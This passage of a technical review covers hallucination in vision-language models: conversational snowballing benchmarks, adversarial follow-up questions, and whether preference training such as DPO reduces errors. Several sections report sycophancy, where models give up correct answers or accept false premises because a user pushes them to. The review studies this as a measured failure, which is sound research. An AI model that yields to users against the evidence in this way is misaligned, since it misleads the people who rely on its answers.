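*Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this design. Its test, MMHalSnowball, has 4,973 conversations built from existing questions about photographs, such as "What color are the trousers?" For each question, ChatGPT wrote a wrong answer and then an image description of under 100 words that supports it. In each conversation, the user asks for a detailed description, the assistant gives the false one, and the user then asks the question. Three people checked a sample of 400 conversations, and each found that the description supported the wrong answer in at least 95% of them.

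The tested model replies with a word or a phrase. Its accuracy under four histories, in percent, was:

| | No history | Accurate description | Irrelevant exchange | False description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 89.3 | 65.4 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.1 | 90.9 | 70.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 20.0 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62.1 | 75.4 | 56.5 | 21.4 |
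| InstructBLIP-7B | 59.9 | 86.1 | 54.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4V | 60.5 | n/a | n/a | 52.0 |

The false description lowered the scores of the 15 open models by between 31 and 73 points. The irrelevant exchange lowered the scores of 13 of them by between 0.5 and 8 points, and that of InstructBLIP-13B by about 11. The row for the remaining model, mPLUG-Owl2, is unusable because it lists 60.47% without history and 77.12% after the irrelevant exchange, but gives the difference as a loss of 0.82 points. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the error causes the drop, not the length of the context. However, their control for length is rough, because they replaced a whole description with a single question and answer.

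An accurate description contains the answer, so the models could have gained by copying it, without seeing the image any better. Copying would also explain most of the loss after a false description. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the exact false answer from the description to 78% of the questions it had answered correctly without a history. GPT-4V did so for 23%, and it sometimes replied that the earlier description was wrong.

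ChatGPT wrote these false descriptions, but models can also be misled by their own errors. In a preliminary study, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 describe images, then asked the models about the errors in their descriptions. The models repeated the error on more than 59% of the questions that they answered correctly when asked separately.

In the discrimination part of the test, models answer questions such as "Is there a tree in this image?" about objects that ChatGPT chose because they would suit the scene but are absent. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "No" to 81.7% of these questions without a history and to 1.1% after a description that mentioned the object. Qwen-VL-Chat fell from 91.7% to 2.5%. One false mention can therefore almost eliminate correct denials, but because "No" is always the right answer here, these scores don't measure how well a model separates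 present objects from absent ones. Accuracy fell less on questions about how objects relate to each other, from 83.8% to 38.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### Misleading questions without a planted error

A conversation history can also make a model's answers worse without containing a planted falsehood. *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning* (Park, Qian and colleagues, 2024) puts one extra question before each item in existing test sets and has the tested model answer it. The resulting benchmark, EvalDial, uses three kinds of extra question. General questions suit any image ("What is the dominant color in the image?"), and random questions come from a dataset about other images. Adversarial questions concern the image itself, and a search procedure selects them because they lead the model to a worse final answer.

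The search works by trial and error:

1. A second vision-language model writes a question about the image.
2. The tested model answers it and then answers the original test question.
3. The procedure adds random noise to the numerical form of the second model's instructions, so that it writes a different question.
4. If the tested model's final answer is now further from the right one, the procedure keeps the change and starts again from there.

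The table below shows the average changes in score relative to no history. The first three columns cover short answers to questions from three datasets, and the last three cover captions. All figures are percentages.

| | Answers, general | Answers, random | Answers, adversarial | Captions, general | Captions, random | Captions, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −2.5 | −1.7 | −13.1 | −2.4 | −3.4 | −21.0 |
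| InstructBLIP-7B | −2.9 | −3.7 | −7.5 | −52.8 | −50.4 | −59.6 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | −18.2 | −35.1 | −37.7 | −10.6 | −19.9 | −43.5 |

A harmless exchange had little effect on LLaVA-1.5's performance, but an adversarial one clearly reduced it. MiniGPT-4, however, lost almost as much accuracy after random questions as after adversarial ones, and InstructBLIP's caption scores halved after any exchange. These two models may just have been poor at conversation. The caption scores also measure similarity to human-written captions, so a change in style or length can lower them without introducing new errors.

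The adversarial results are close to a worst case, because the search tries many questions and keeps the most harmful. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write misleading questions directly, LLaVA's scores did not clearly fall. Some of the selected questions may also work because the model's answer was unstable and any rewording could have changed it.

The researchers did find a sign that the model relied on the earlier exchange. They measured how sensitive the probability of LLaVA's answer was to small changes in the dialogue tokens, as a share of its total sensitivity to dialogue and image tokens. The share averaged 0.37 for 500 hallucinated answers and 0.19 for 500 correct ones. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the copying in MMHalSnowball.

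### Conversations with more turns

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, extended the idea to six turns, with 2,000 conversations in the test set. The first two questions concern things in the image. The third assumes something false, in the style of "Why is the dog running?" when there is no dog. The fourth refers back to the false detail with a pronoun, and the fifth asks for a conclusion based on it. The sixth tells the model to look closely at the image again. Models answer in their own words, so this is generation, though the right answer to the third question is to reject its premise. GPT-5 judges each answer against a reference. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the eleven models:

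| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.3 | 27.0 | 32.8 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 |

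The models' accuracies are within 17 points of each other on the first turn but up to 65 points apart by the fifth, so a model's accuracy on the first question is a poor predictor of how it handles a false premise later. Even Seed-1.6 answered turns 3 to 5 all correctly in only 41.7% of the conversations.

Jiang and colleagues take the low scores in the middle and the recovery at the end as proof that the history suppresses what the model has seen without erasing it. The design can't establish this because the question changes at every turn. Accuracy already falls sharply at turn 2, before the main attack, and nine of the eleven models did better at turn 6 than at turn 1, which suggests that the last question is easier. Repeating the turn 1 question at the end, or asking the turn 6 question without a history, would separate the effect of the history from the difficulty of the question. The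 false premise also comes from the user, so a failure at turn 3 may reflect a readiness to go along with the user more than an earlier mistake by the model.

*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) made a more direct comparison. GPT-4o invented a user with a practical goal and asked a series of questions about the objects in an image, some of them about objects that weren't there. Five models answered in their own words, given either the whole conversation or each question in isolation. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and two versions of InternVL.

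When the models could see the conversation history, including their own earlier answers and any mistakes in them, the average hallucination score rose by 11.7 points. Li and colleagues used the GPT-4 grading scheme from MMHal-Bench and converted its 0 to 6 scale into a percentage, so the rise equals about 0.7 points on the original scale. The share of mentioned objects that were in the image fell by 5.6 points. Coverage of the image's contents fell by 5.7 points because the models tended to repeat and elaborate on what they had already said.

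This comparison has weaknesses. The examiner chooses each question based on the previous answers, so the two conditions may not contain the same questions. A follow-up question can also be hard to understand without the earlier turns, which would make the condition without history look worse than it should. The grading scheme is a poor guide to individual answers, since its correlation with human counts of hallucinations ranged from −0.02 to 0.33 across four models. Still, several measures moved in the same direction, so the effect is unlikely to be only a quirk of one grader.

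### A correct history and a self-written one

If errors in the history do harm, a correct history should be harmless or helpful. *MULTIVERSE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 647 conversations of about four turns, covering charts, mathematics, code and photographs. In one condition, the earlier assistant turns were reference answers that GPT-4o wrote and people reviewed. In the other, they were the tested model's own answers.

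With the reference history, scores tended to rise from turn to turn for 16 of the 18 models, although the questions became harder. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 9.1 at the first turn to 31.8 at the fourth, while GPT-4o's barely changed and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 52.1 to 46.2. Models generally did worse when the history contained their own answers instead. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the largest drop, which Lee and colleagues give as 44.64%.

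These scores measure the general quality of long answers, not hallucination. GPT-4o grades each answer against a checklist and a reference answer, and the final score is the product of the two grades. Because GPT-4o is also the grader, a history of its answers shows the model what length, tone and level of detail score well. That may explain much of LLaVA-1.5-7B's improvement, and also why a model loses points when the history is in its own style. MultiVerse suggests that a difference in style caused the large drops of the Qwen2.5-VL models. Like MMHalSnowball, it finds that a correct history helps most models, but it can't show that errors in a model's own history caused the losses.

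### Does length matter apart from content?

Three further results suggest that content matters more than length, at least in short conversations. The clearest comes from EvalDial, where Park and colleagues varied the number and type of extra exchanges before questions from one dataset. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 55.8% with no extra exchanges, 53.4% after four general ones, and 53.2% after four random ones. A single adversarial exchange lowered the score further than either of these, to 49.0%, and adding three more lowered it only to 48.5%.

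In the July 2026 comparison, when models saw the conversation history, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image started near 26%, rose to between 30% and 32% within the first third of the conversation, and then levelled off. Without the history, it stayed between 21% and 25% after the opening turns. Li and colleagues suggest that attention to the image weakens as the dialogue grows, but if length were the main cause, the rate should have kept rising. The levelling-off fits better with the idea that a few early claims shape what the model says later.

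Jiang and colleagues also deleted either the first or the second turn of their conversations, so that the false premise came earlier. Accuracy then fell earlier too, which would not have happened if the fall depended on the number of turns.

These results don't rule out an effect of length in longer conversations. The histories in these experiments are a short description or a few turns, whereas a real conversation can run to many thousands of words. Harmless text can also seriously disrupt a weak model, as it did with MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP.

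The results don't fully explain the LongHalQA scores either, because the final question in MMHalSnowball and EvalDial points to one fact, whereas LongHalQA requires the model to search the whole conversation for an error. To separate the effects of length and searching, a test would need to put the same error into conversations of different lengths, ask about it directly in one version, and have the model search for it in another.

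### Long answers

A related argument about length concerns the model's own output. In captions, hallucinated objects tend to appear near the end, and a common explanation is that errors accumulate as the text grows. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (ICCV 2025), Zheng, Qian and colleagues argue that the cause is the model's reliance on context, not length itself. They studied free descriptions of 500 COCO images by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, so their study covers long generated text but not discrimination.

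For each hallucinated object, the researchers divided its position in the description by the description's length. They then either cropped the image to roughly its central third, or added sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinated objects appear earlier, and adding more sentences made them appear earlier still. The researchers' explanation is that the model avoids repetition while still aiming for a complete answer, so after mentioning the objects it recognises, it adds ones it identifies with less confidence.

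The measure shows where errors occur but not how many there are. Suppose a caption of the desk names a laptop, a mug, a lamp, a mouse and the desk, in that order, and the mouse is an error. The mouse is fourth of five. If the prompt has already described the laptop and the mug, the model might name only the lamp, the mouse and the desk. The mouse is then second of three, which is earlier by this measure, although the model has made the same single error.

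A second experiment supports the researchers' view more directly. They appended "There is also" to finished captions to make the model name one more object, which was likely to be invented. They then compared the model's attention to the image for this object with its attention for each object in the caption. High similarity indicated that a caption object was hallucinated. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, similarity separated hallucinated objects from real ones with a score of 82.3, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Position in the caption alone scored 70.7, so something other than position helps identify the false objects.

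The study also qualifies the finding that accurate text helps. In MMHalSnowball, the accurate description contained the answer to the next question. Here, the prompt asked for details that the description had left out, and the accurate sentences made the errors appear earlier. A correct history helps when the model can take the answer from it.

### Reducing the influence of the history

Zhong and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no training. Residual visual decoding runs the model twice for each token, once with the history and once without it, and mixes the results:

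$$z(y) = \alpha\, z(y \mid v, q) + (1-\alpha)\, z(y \mid v, h, q)$$

Here $z$ is the model's raw score for a possible next token $y$, $v$ is the image, $h$ is the history and $q$ is the current question. The method sets the weight $\alpha$ by comparing the model's prediction from the image and question with its prediction from the question alone. If the two differ greatly, the question probably depends on the image, so the method gives the history less weight.

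With this method, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy after a false description rose from 15.0% to 32.8%. Its accuracy on a three-option test of whether it could recall a six-digit number from the earlier turn fell only from 92.8% to 91.5%. A more aggressive version raised accuracy after a false description to 59.4%, but recall dropped to 49.9%. The model can evidently still use the image, but stronger protection against a false history also makes it worse at recalling useful information from that history. Telling the model in the prompt to answer from the image slightly lowered its accuracy after a false description, from 15.0% to 13.4%.

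The same method had almost no effect on MM-Snowball. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at turn 3 was 1.70% without it and 1.45% with it. This is probably because the turn 3 question itself contains the false premise, so removing the history doesn't remove the error. At turn 4, the question contains a pronoun that makes no sense without the history.

Jiang and colleagues combined this kind of mixing with a second step, which feeds image information back into the model's intermediate layers when its next token is uncertain. They call the method conflict-aware visual rectification. At turns 3 to 5, it raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.30 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.15 points is three answers out of 2,000) and by 0.30 to 0.55 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These gains are too small to support their claim that the method significantly flattens the decline in accuracy.

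Training on misleading histories appears more promising. In adversarial instruction tuning, Park and colleagues inserted general, random and adversarial exchanges into LLaVA's ordinary training conversations. They left the inserted answers out of the loss, so the model learned to answer the original questions after a misleading exchange, but not to produce the misleading answers. Without this masking, accuracy on one dataset was 32.8% even when the test included no history, compared with 47.2% with masking.

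After the training, adversarial exchanges lowered the model's accuracy on questions by 5.4% and its caption scores by 1.4%, compared with 13.1% and 21.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The training data included examples from five of the six test datasets, which probably made the task easier. But the improvement also appeared on the sixth, WHOOPS, a collection of deliberately strange images. On WHOOPS, an adversarial exchange lowered the model's caption score from 42.8 to 42.2 and LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 39.7 to 34.8.

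Adversarial instruction tuning is supervised training in which each question has one correct answer and no rejected answer. The idea would be easy to apply to DPO, because the misleading turns are part of the prompt, which DPO's loss already excludes. Some later preference datasets contain multi-turn conversations.

### Discrimination and preference-trained models

The studies mostly measure generation, and few of their models are useful for judging preference training:

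| | What the model produces | Ability | Models with known preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | a word or phrase, sometimes "yes" or "no" | mostly generation, some discrimination | GPT-4V |
| Park and colleagues | short answers and captions | mostly generation | none |
| Jiang and colleagues | free answers | generation | Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-5 and other recent models |
| Li and colleagues | free answers | generation | Qwen2.5-VL, RLAIF-V, Sentinel |
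| Lee and colleagues | long free answers | generation | Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-4o and other commercial models |
| Zheng and colleagues | long descriptions | generation | none |

In a side experiment, Li and colleagues turned the claims from their conversations into yes-or-no questions and asked the same models these questions separately. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 66.9% of the questions correctly, but only 58.4% of the matching claims in its conversations were right. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 61.7% and 58.5%. As with the captions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the models made some claims in free text that they rejected when asked directly. Because the models answered the questions without seeing the conversation, this result doesn't show how well they would have judged the same claims with it.

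Qwen2.5-VL still performed worse with a bad conversation history, even though its training included DPO with images. The 7B version fell to 3.2% at the fifth turn of MM-Snowball, and the 72B version lost the most from its own history in MultiVerse. Neither result isolates the effect of DPO, because there are no versions of these models trained without it for comparison.

Li and colleagues compared four remedies for hallucination with their base models, using conversations about 200 images. Two of the remedies use preference training: RLAIF-V, applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Sentinel, applied to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had already been trained with DPO. Only RLAIF-V consistently reduced hallucination. The other three remedies did about as well as their base models or worse. RLAIF-V's benefit therefore extends beyond single descriptions to free answers in a conversation. The comparison doesn't show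 whether RLAIF-V made the model less dependent on its earlier answers or simply more accurate at every turn. To find out, researchers would have to test both LLaVA-1.5-7B and its RLAIF-V version with and without the conversation history.

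## Tests of the same model before and after preference training

No published study appears to have tested the same model before and after preference training on LongHalQA or any other multiple-choice test about long descriptions or conversations. The evidence is indirect and comes from a multiple-choice test with two short turns, tests on short questions and captions, and one test with long prompts and written answers.

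### When the user disagrees

*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after DPO on multiple-choice questions with a conversation history. Its benchmark, MM-SY, measures sycophancy, here meaning giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. MM-SY has 1,500 questions of ten types, such as colour, counting and object presence.

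For the desk photograph, the user might ask what colour the mug is and offer four options. The model picks blue. The user then suggests the answer is red and asks the model to answer again. To respond well, the model must check the user's claim against the image, so this is a discrimination task with a conversation history, although each turn is only a sentence or two long.

The researchers also measured the opposite case, in which the model's first answer is wrong and the user suggests the right one. They tried three remedies: a prompt telling the model to be confident, supervised fine-tuning, and DPO. The table shows the percentage of the user's suggestions that the model accepted.

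| | Wrong suggestion accepted | Right suggestion accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.6 | 98.6 | 4 |
| Confident prompt | 87 | 88 | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25 | 42 | 17 |
| DPO | 5 | 2 | −3 |

A model that checked the image would accept most right suggestions and few wrong ones, so the difference would be large. This model agreed with nearly everything before DPO and almost nothing afterwards, and in both cases its answer depended little on whether the user was right. The two columns use different questions, since the model had answered one set correctly and the other incorrectly, so differences of a few points mean little.

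The drop in accepted valid corrections is surprising because the training rewarded accepting them. The preference data consisted of 10,000 two-turn dialogues, in which the preferred answer either kept a correct choice or adopted a valid correction. The training gave equal weight to the losses for these two types. Li and colleagues also found that all their remedies increased the model's attention to the image in its upper layers, but this evidently did not make the DPO model better at judging corrections.

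Supervised fine-tuning was best at separating right from wrong suggestions, but the comparison with DPO is uneven. Supervised fine-tuning mixed 1,000 of the special dialogues into 664,000 ordinary examples, while DPO used ten times as many of the dialogues. The DPO pairs also had the same two-turn form as the test. The experiment therefore shows what DPO can do when its data closely match the test, but most preference training uses captions and answers to single questions.

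### Yes-or-no questions

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, examined that more usual kind of training. The study compares LLaVA-1.5-7B with four publicly released versions of it that had gone through preference training:

- RLAIF-V learned from an open model's checks of single claims.
- CHAIR-DPO learned from pairs ranked by the object errors that CHAIR counts.
- CSR learned from its own scores for its answers, adjusted by a separate model that measures how well a text fits an image.
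- HA-DPO learned from rejected answers with inserted hallucinations.

The table below shows their results on POPE, averaged over the random, popular and adversarial settings. POPE's short questions test discrimination without long input. The last two columns compare each version with the base model adjusted to answer "yes" equally often. All figures are percentages except the difference, which is in percentage points.

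| | Accuracy | Yes ratio | Difference from adjusted base model | Same answer as adjusted base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.9 | 42.1 | n/a | n/a |
| RLAIF-V | 82.3 | 34.0 | −0.2 | 96.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 86.4 | 40.7 | +0.2 | 98.5 |
| CSR | 86.9 | 41.9 | +0.1 | 99.3 |
| HA-DPO | 85.3 | 39.5 | −0.3 | 94.8 |

None of the four was clearly more accurate than the base model, and RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points worse, depending on the setting. The right answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", but the base model answered "yes" to only 42%, and RLAIF-V did so even less often. In the adversarial setting, the published figures imply that RLAIF-V wrongly answered "yes" for about 3% of the absent objects, compared with 9% for the base model. But it correctly answered "yes" for only 66% of the objects that were present, down from 79%.

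Lee then asked whether this change went beyond a greater readiness to say "no". The method, yes-matching, works as follows:

1. For each question, take the base model's log-probability of "yes" minus its log-probability of "no". The model answers "yes" if this score is above zero.
2. Split the images randomly into two halves.
3. On the first half, find a constant that, when added to every score, makes the base model answer "yes" as often as the preference-trained model.
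4. Add the same constant to the scores on the second half, and compare the resulting answers with those of the preference-trained model.
5. Swap the halves, repeat the procedure for five random splits, and combine the results.

Suppose the base model's score is 1.5 for "Is there a lamp?" and 0.4 for "Is there a mouse?", so it answers "yes" to both. Adding a constant of −0.6 changes the scores to 0.9 and −0.2, and the model now correctly answers "no" about the mouse. It hasn't learned anything about the photograph, because adding the same constant to every score leaves their order unchanged. If preference training had improved the model's perception, it should have raised the scores of present objects relative to absent ones. The trained model would then beat the adjusted base model.

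With the adjustment, the accuracies differed by at most 0.79 points across all four versions and three settings, and 94.1 to 99.4% of the answers were the same. CSR's agreement was high partly because the training had changed few of its answers. RLAIF-V is a stronger case. In the adversarial setting, its yes ratio was 9.3 points below the base model's, so without the adjustment the two could have agreed on at most 90.7% of the questions. With it, they agreed on 96.5%. The training changed some other answers, but the improvements and the new errors cancelled out.

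The study excluded POVID from its main comparison because POVID did not reduce the number of objects the model named correctly. POVID answered "yes" 2.6 to 4.4 points more often than the base model. After yes-matching, its accuracy ranged from 0.85 points below the base model's to 0.16 points above it. Preference training can thus move the yes ratio in either direction without helping the model tell present objects from absent ones.

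Lee also tested the models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about general visual ability. The base model scored 32.9%, and none of the four main versions differed significantly from it. The largest difference was a gain of 0.73 points for RLAIF-V, with a 95% interval from −1.20 to 2.73, so the test could have missed a small improvement. MMStar is closer to LongHalQA in format than POPE is, but its questions are short and do not require finding an error in a text.

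### Some methods may do better

Other experiments suggest that preference training can improve discrimination on short questions. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced oriented pickup preference optimization, or OPPO, which uses two altered copies of the image for each training question. One enlarges the region the model attends to most, and the other adds noise. The loss combines DPO with a term that makes the correct answer more likely when the relevant part of the image is clearer. Another term emphasises the words that differ between the preferred and rejected answers, and a third limits changes in the model's token probabilities.

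They applied this and three existing methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 8,000 examples from RLAIF-V and TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in images. POPE accuracy rose from 84.9% for the original model to 87.9% with OPPO and 88.1% with CHiP, which compares answers at several levels of detail and also compares images.

Zou and colleagues do not list yes ratios in these results, but the accuracy $a$ and precision $s$ imply them. When half the objects are present, the yes ratio is

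$$r = \frac{a - 0.5}{2s - 1}$$

This gives a "yes" rate of about 45% for the original model, OPPO and CHiP. The gain of about three points therefore can't come from a change in how often the models answer "yes". OPPO and CHiP must have recognised more of the present objects and wrongly accepted fewer absent ones.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The precision listed for ordinary DPO can't be right, because it would mean that the model recognised more than 100% of the objects present. mDPO, which adds an image term to DPO, has exactly the same accuracy and precision on two different base models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a stronger model, the four methods raised POPE accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points.

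The two studies also disagree about RLAIF-V. Zou and colleagues list a POPE accuracy of 88.1% for it, above their base model's 84.9%, whereas Lee measured 82.3%, below a base score of 86.9%. Zou and colleagues include their figure only for reference, so it is less useful for a before-and-after comparison. Their own training data may help explain why OPPO and CHiP did better, because it included both requests for descriptions and questions with one-word answers, which are more like the prompts in POPE.

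### What a change in the yes ratio would do on LongHalQA

Saying "no" more often lowered RLAIF-V's accuracy on POPE because the base model already said "no" too often. But it could raise accuracy on long input. On LongHalQA, most models say "yes" to nearly every description, although only 36.7% match their images.

Preference training could raise a model's accuracy on binary questions without teaching it to find any errors. Suppose a model always answers "yes" to these descriptions before training and rejects a random 10% of them afterward. It would gain 6.3 points on faulty descriptions and lose 3.7 on matching ones, so its accuracy would rise by 2.7 points (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

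In the multiple-choice form, the model must also choose among three reasons. If it guessed, it would pick the right one a third of the time, so it would gain only 2.1 points on faulty descriptions and still lose 3.7 on matching ones, for a net loss of 1.6 points. Testing both forms before and after training could therefore help distinguish a change in the yes ratio from a better ability to find errors. A multiple-choice gain would be better evidence of improvement, especially if the model picked the right reason for more of the faulty texts.

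### Fewer errors and fewer objects in captions

Preference training had a much larger effect on captions. Lee asked the models to describe 500 COCO images in detail, which tests long answers to a short prompt. In the table, the error rate is the percentage of object mentions that are wrong, and coverage is the percentage of labelled object types that the captions include.

| | Error rate | Coverage | Object types per caption | Words per caption |
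|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4 | 80.5 | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 84 |

All four versions made fewer errors but also named fewer kinds of objects. An F1 score that combines correctness with coverage did not improve significantly for any of them. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the base model's, so comparing word counts would not have shown the loss of coverage.

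To find out how much of the improvement required training, Lee made the base model end its answers earlier. A language model ends an answer by generating a special token, and adding a constant to that token's score at each step makes the model generate it sooner. For each trained version, Lee chose a constant that lowered the base model's coverage to the same level, then compared the two models' error rates.

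RLAIF-V's error rate was 11.0 points lower than the unchanged base model's, and 4.3 points lower at equal coverage. Early stopping therefore reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement, along with 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. On another 500 COCO images, the shares were 58%, 61% and 74%, respectively. HA-DPO's improvement was too small to estimate the share reliably.

The result depends partly on the benchmark. On AMBER, early stopping reproduced 64% of CHAIR-DPO's improvement and all of CSR's, but only 20% of RLAIF-V's. RLAIF-V's coverage had fallen by only 1.8 points there, so the base model did not have to stop much earlier to match that coverage.

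The trained models had mostly learned to write about fewer kinds of objects. Ending captions sooner does not explain their scores, since at equal coverage their captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as those of the shortened base model. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR continue their captions, they recovered only 2 to 9% of the lost coverage on COCO, and 94 to 96% of the additional object mentions repeated something already in the caption.

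Preference training can reduce errors without reducing coverage. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, OPPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's error rate on AMBER from 8.8% to 2.3% and raised its coverage from 50.1% to 59.3%. With LLaVA-NeXT, however, coverage fell from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### A test on another model's captions

One of Lee's analyses comes closer to the task of checking a long text. It gave each trained model the base model's captions, which averaged about 90 words and together contained 3,177 correct object mentions and 534 wrong ones. It then measured how much preference training had changed each object word's log-probability at the start of the word.

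RLAIF-V lowered the log-probability of wrong objects by 6.9 on average and that of correct objects by 2.7. This difference of 4.2 fell to 0.9 when the captions were paired with the wrong images, so most of it depended on the image. For the other three versions, the difference was about 0.5 or less and did not depend on having the right image.

RLAIF-V therefore learned something about which objects in a description belong to the photograph, but it was no better than the adjusted base model at answering questions about such objects. This fits the distinction between giving a false caption a low probability and answering that it is false.

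The analysis measures probabilities at words the researcher has already identified, whereas in LongHalQA the model must find the error itself and choose an explanation. The analysis also covers only objects, and all of Lee's models share one base model from 2023.

### Four stages of InternVL3.5

Newer models usually go through several kinds of training. The developers of InternVL3.5, an open model family from 2025, released versions from successive stages, so researchers can see at which stage a change begins. Zhou and colleagues tested four model sizes after each of four stages: pretraining, instruction tuning, mixed preference optimization (MPO, which combines DPO with other losses), and further reinforcement learning.

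They argue that reinforcement learning for helpfulness makes models more sycophantic. Their sycophancy questions contain a false assumption. For example, they ask how serious the cancer in a scan is when the scan shows none. The table gives error rates in percent for these questions and for questions about objects.

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | MPO | Further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
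| Sycophancy, 8B | 18.5 | 26.5 | 28.0 | 36.5 |
| Sycophancy, 14B | 24.5 | 30.5 | 31.0 | 39.0 |
| Sycophancy, 30B | 12.5 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| Sycophancy, 38B | 26.5 | 24.5 | 27.5 | 33.5 |
| Objects, 8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Objects, 14B | 36.8 | 34.1 | 33.8 | 34.1 |
| Objects, 30B | 35.0 | 36.1 | 34.6 | 33.0 |
| Objects, 38B | 36.3 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 32.7 |

Sycophancy rose by 6 to 9.5 points during instruction tuning in three of the four sizes, before any preference training on images. The preference stage added only 0.5 to 3 points. Further reinforcement learning added 6 to 8.5 points in three sizes but lowered the rate by 2 points in the 30B model. These figures only partly support the claim about reinforcement learning, and they give little reason to blame the preference stage. The rounding of the rates suggests that the test had 200 questions, so the largest increase in the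 preference stage would amount to six questions.

Errors about objects, which fit the definition of hallucination used here more closely, followed a different pattern and were lower after the final stage than after pretraining in all four model sizes. On the yes-or-no questions, which test discrimination, the preference stage changed the error rate by less than a point. Further reinforcement learning then raised it by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

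Zhou and colleagues also suggest that models learn to invent an answer instead of admitting uncertainty. This idea can't be tested on InternVL3.5, because after pretraining it already failed at least 99.5% of the questions it should have declined, so later training could hardly make it worse.

Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B, another model in the same study, is a counterexample. Its overall hallucination rate was 39.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 37.5% after reinforcement learning, while its sycophancy rate fell from 23% to 22%. When the model reasoned before answering, reinforcement learning raised the overall rate from 36.2% to 37.0%. Differences this small are hard to interpret because the automatic hallucination measure agreed with human judgements in only 74% of cases.

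### Longer and misleading prompts

The InternVL3.5 comparison used the original prompts, most of which are short. Zhou and colleagues also made a harder version of their benchmark through fuzzing, a software-testing method that automatically alters inputs to find failures. Fuzzing raised the average prompt length from 122 to 2,042, apparently in characters, or roughly 350 words.

The added text can be irrelevant background, instructions that repeat one another, or a complicated sentence around a simple question. Some prompts cite a supposed expert, and others mention a misleading possibility before denying it. The procedure can also restyle the image, add stickers or supply several copies of it. It uses either step-by-step improvements or reinforcement learning to search for the combinations that produce the most hallucinations.

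Fuzzing raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate from 29.8% to 36.5% and GPT-5.2's from 28.2% to 34.2%. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash correctly said that an image contained no car, then changed its answer after fuzzing restyled the image and added a misleading mention to the prompt.

These tests use long input but do not isolate the effect of its length, because the search selects harmful content and the image may change along with the text. In EvalDial, one exchange chosen to mislead the model did more damage than four harmless ones, so the content of the added text could matter more than its length here too. To measure the effect of preference training, the researchers would need to give a model the same altered prompts before and after the training, since creating new prompts for each version would change the test as well as the model.

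### A large loss on document questions

The only large before-and-after change on long prompts is on KIE-HVQA, a test in which models extract information from degraded documents such as invoices. Zou and colleagues used it alongside TextHalu-Bench, which tests how well models read text in scenes. The table gives scores for a base model with about 7 billion parameters and four preference-trained versions of it. Accuracy is in percent, and similarity compares the model's answer with the correct one.

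| | KIE-HVQA accuracy | KIE-HVQA similarity | TextHalu-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.5 | 59.7 | 64.9 |
| DPO | 29.0 | 42.5 | 65.2 |
| mDPO | 27.8 | 40.6 | 66.2 |
| CHiP | 28.4 | 41.7 | 65.9 |
| OPPO | 31.6 | 47.4 | 66.3 |

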